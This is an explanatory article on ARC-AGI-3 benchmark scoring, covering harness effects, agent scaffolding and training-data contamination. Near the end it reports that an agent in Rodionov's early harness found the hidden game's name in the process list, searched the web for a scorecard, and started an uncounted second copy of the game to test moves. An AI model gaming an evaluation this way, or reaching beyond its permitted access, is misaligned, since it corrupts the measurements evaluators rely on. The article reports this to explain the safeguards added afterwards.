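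The human baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, which leaves out those who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players for one game, wa30, and only five of them finished all nine levels. The baseline for a hard level may therefore come from stronger players than the baseline for an easy one.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline and capped level scores at 1. If the second-best player needs 8 actions, the median player needs 12 and an agent needs 16, the agent's level score is 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one, which uses the median player as the baseline. Scores calculated under different versions of the rules aren't comparable.

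### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC Prize tests models in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a semi-private set of games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, each at the reasoning setting that worked best.

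Faisal (2026) reports Standard scores for newer models in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. That score was presumably achieved with the adapter, since the scores listed for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
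| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable scores highest with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with the adapter. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they now barely distinguish the models, while the Standard scores span 31 percentage points.

The harness can matter more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, and the adapter accounts for the rest of the rise.

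GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had already caused a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done. According to a blog post by Noqta, the model could see that it had moved a purple block but not the hypothesis behind the move. Noqta reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing old context raised the score on public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The models that tried to solve the 8-puzzle one call at a time had a similar handicap.

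According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a customer could get from a model with its maker's own tools. But the Standard score doesn't measure the model alone either, since deciding what to write down is part of the test.

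#### Adding a program that predicts the game

Some teams add far more software. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had an agent write a Python program that predicts how the game will respond to each action. The method works like this:

1. The agent plays some moves and writes a program that should reproduce what happened.
2. A checker compares the program's predictions with every recorded observation.
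3. The agent uses the program to find a sequence of moves that should complete the level.
4. Another program carries out those moves in the real game and stops as soon as the result differs from the prediction.

The agent can therefore discard a bad plan before acting on it, and it discovers a wrong belief as soon as a move has an unexpected result, rather than many moves later. With GPT-5.5, it scored 58.12% on the 25 public games and fully solved 15 of them. Without the added software, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize used the semi-private games, so the difference doesn't isolate the software's effect, but the choice of games is unlikely to explain most of it.

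Rodionov ran each model only once on each game, and the results for individual games are erratic. The older GPT-5.4 scored 41.29% overall but beat GPT-5.5 on some games, including wa30, where it scored 49.77% to GPT-5.5's 9.11%.

Later systems scored higher. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. The agent in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard, using an open model that ran offline on one graphics card for nine hours. It tests its guesses with short batches of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

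### Games that the models already know

StarCraft, Civilization and Pokémon have been famous for decades, so models' training data probably includes strategy guides for all of them. An agent may start a game well because it has memorized a standard opening, then play badly once the position becomes unusual. Using such knowledge is a real ability, but a test that rewards it can overstate how well the agent would handle an unfamiliar task.

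The most direct remedy is a new game, such as hexfolk or the ones in ARC-AGI-3, but a new game doesn't stay new for long. People had submitted nearly a million results from public ARC-AGI-3 games by the time ARC Prize revised its scoring, and later models may have seen some of them in training.

ARC Prize keeps a set of games hidden so that competitors can't memorise them. This protection is strongest when the agent runs offline, as Frieder's did, because using a company's hosted model means sending the hidden game to that company. Even then, developers can train on similar games, so a high score rules out memorised solutions but not extensive practice with the format.

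Organisers can also restrict repeated play. In a preview of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize compared each person's first run at a game with the AI's first run, to measure learning rather than memory. It couldn't guarantee that every recorded first run was the person's first, because people could have played anonymously beforehand, so it turned to controlled testing for its official baselines.

Rodionov's early harness kept the game's name out of the prompt, but the agent could still find it in the list of running programs and then search the web. In one run, it appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material. In another, an agent seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that weren't counted. Rodionov discarded the results from the vulnerable versions, removed the names, cut off web access and blocked second copies.

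Organisers can also alter a familiar game, as planning researchers do when they replace meaningful names with random ones. A StarCraft organiser could instead change a rule, for example by making each Pylon add 6 supply rather than 8, and state the change in the prompt. An agent that relied on remembered openings would build Pylons too late and be blocked more often, while one that planned from the stated rules would build them earlier. Because the change also makes the game slightly harder for everyone, a scripted player that knows the new number should play both versions for comparison.
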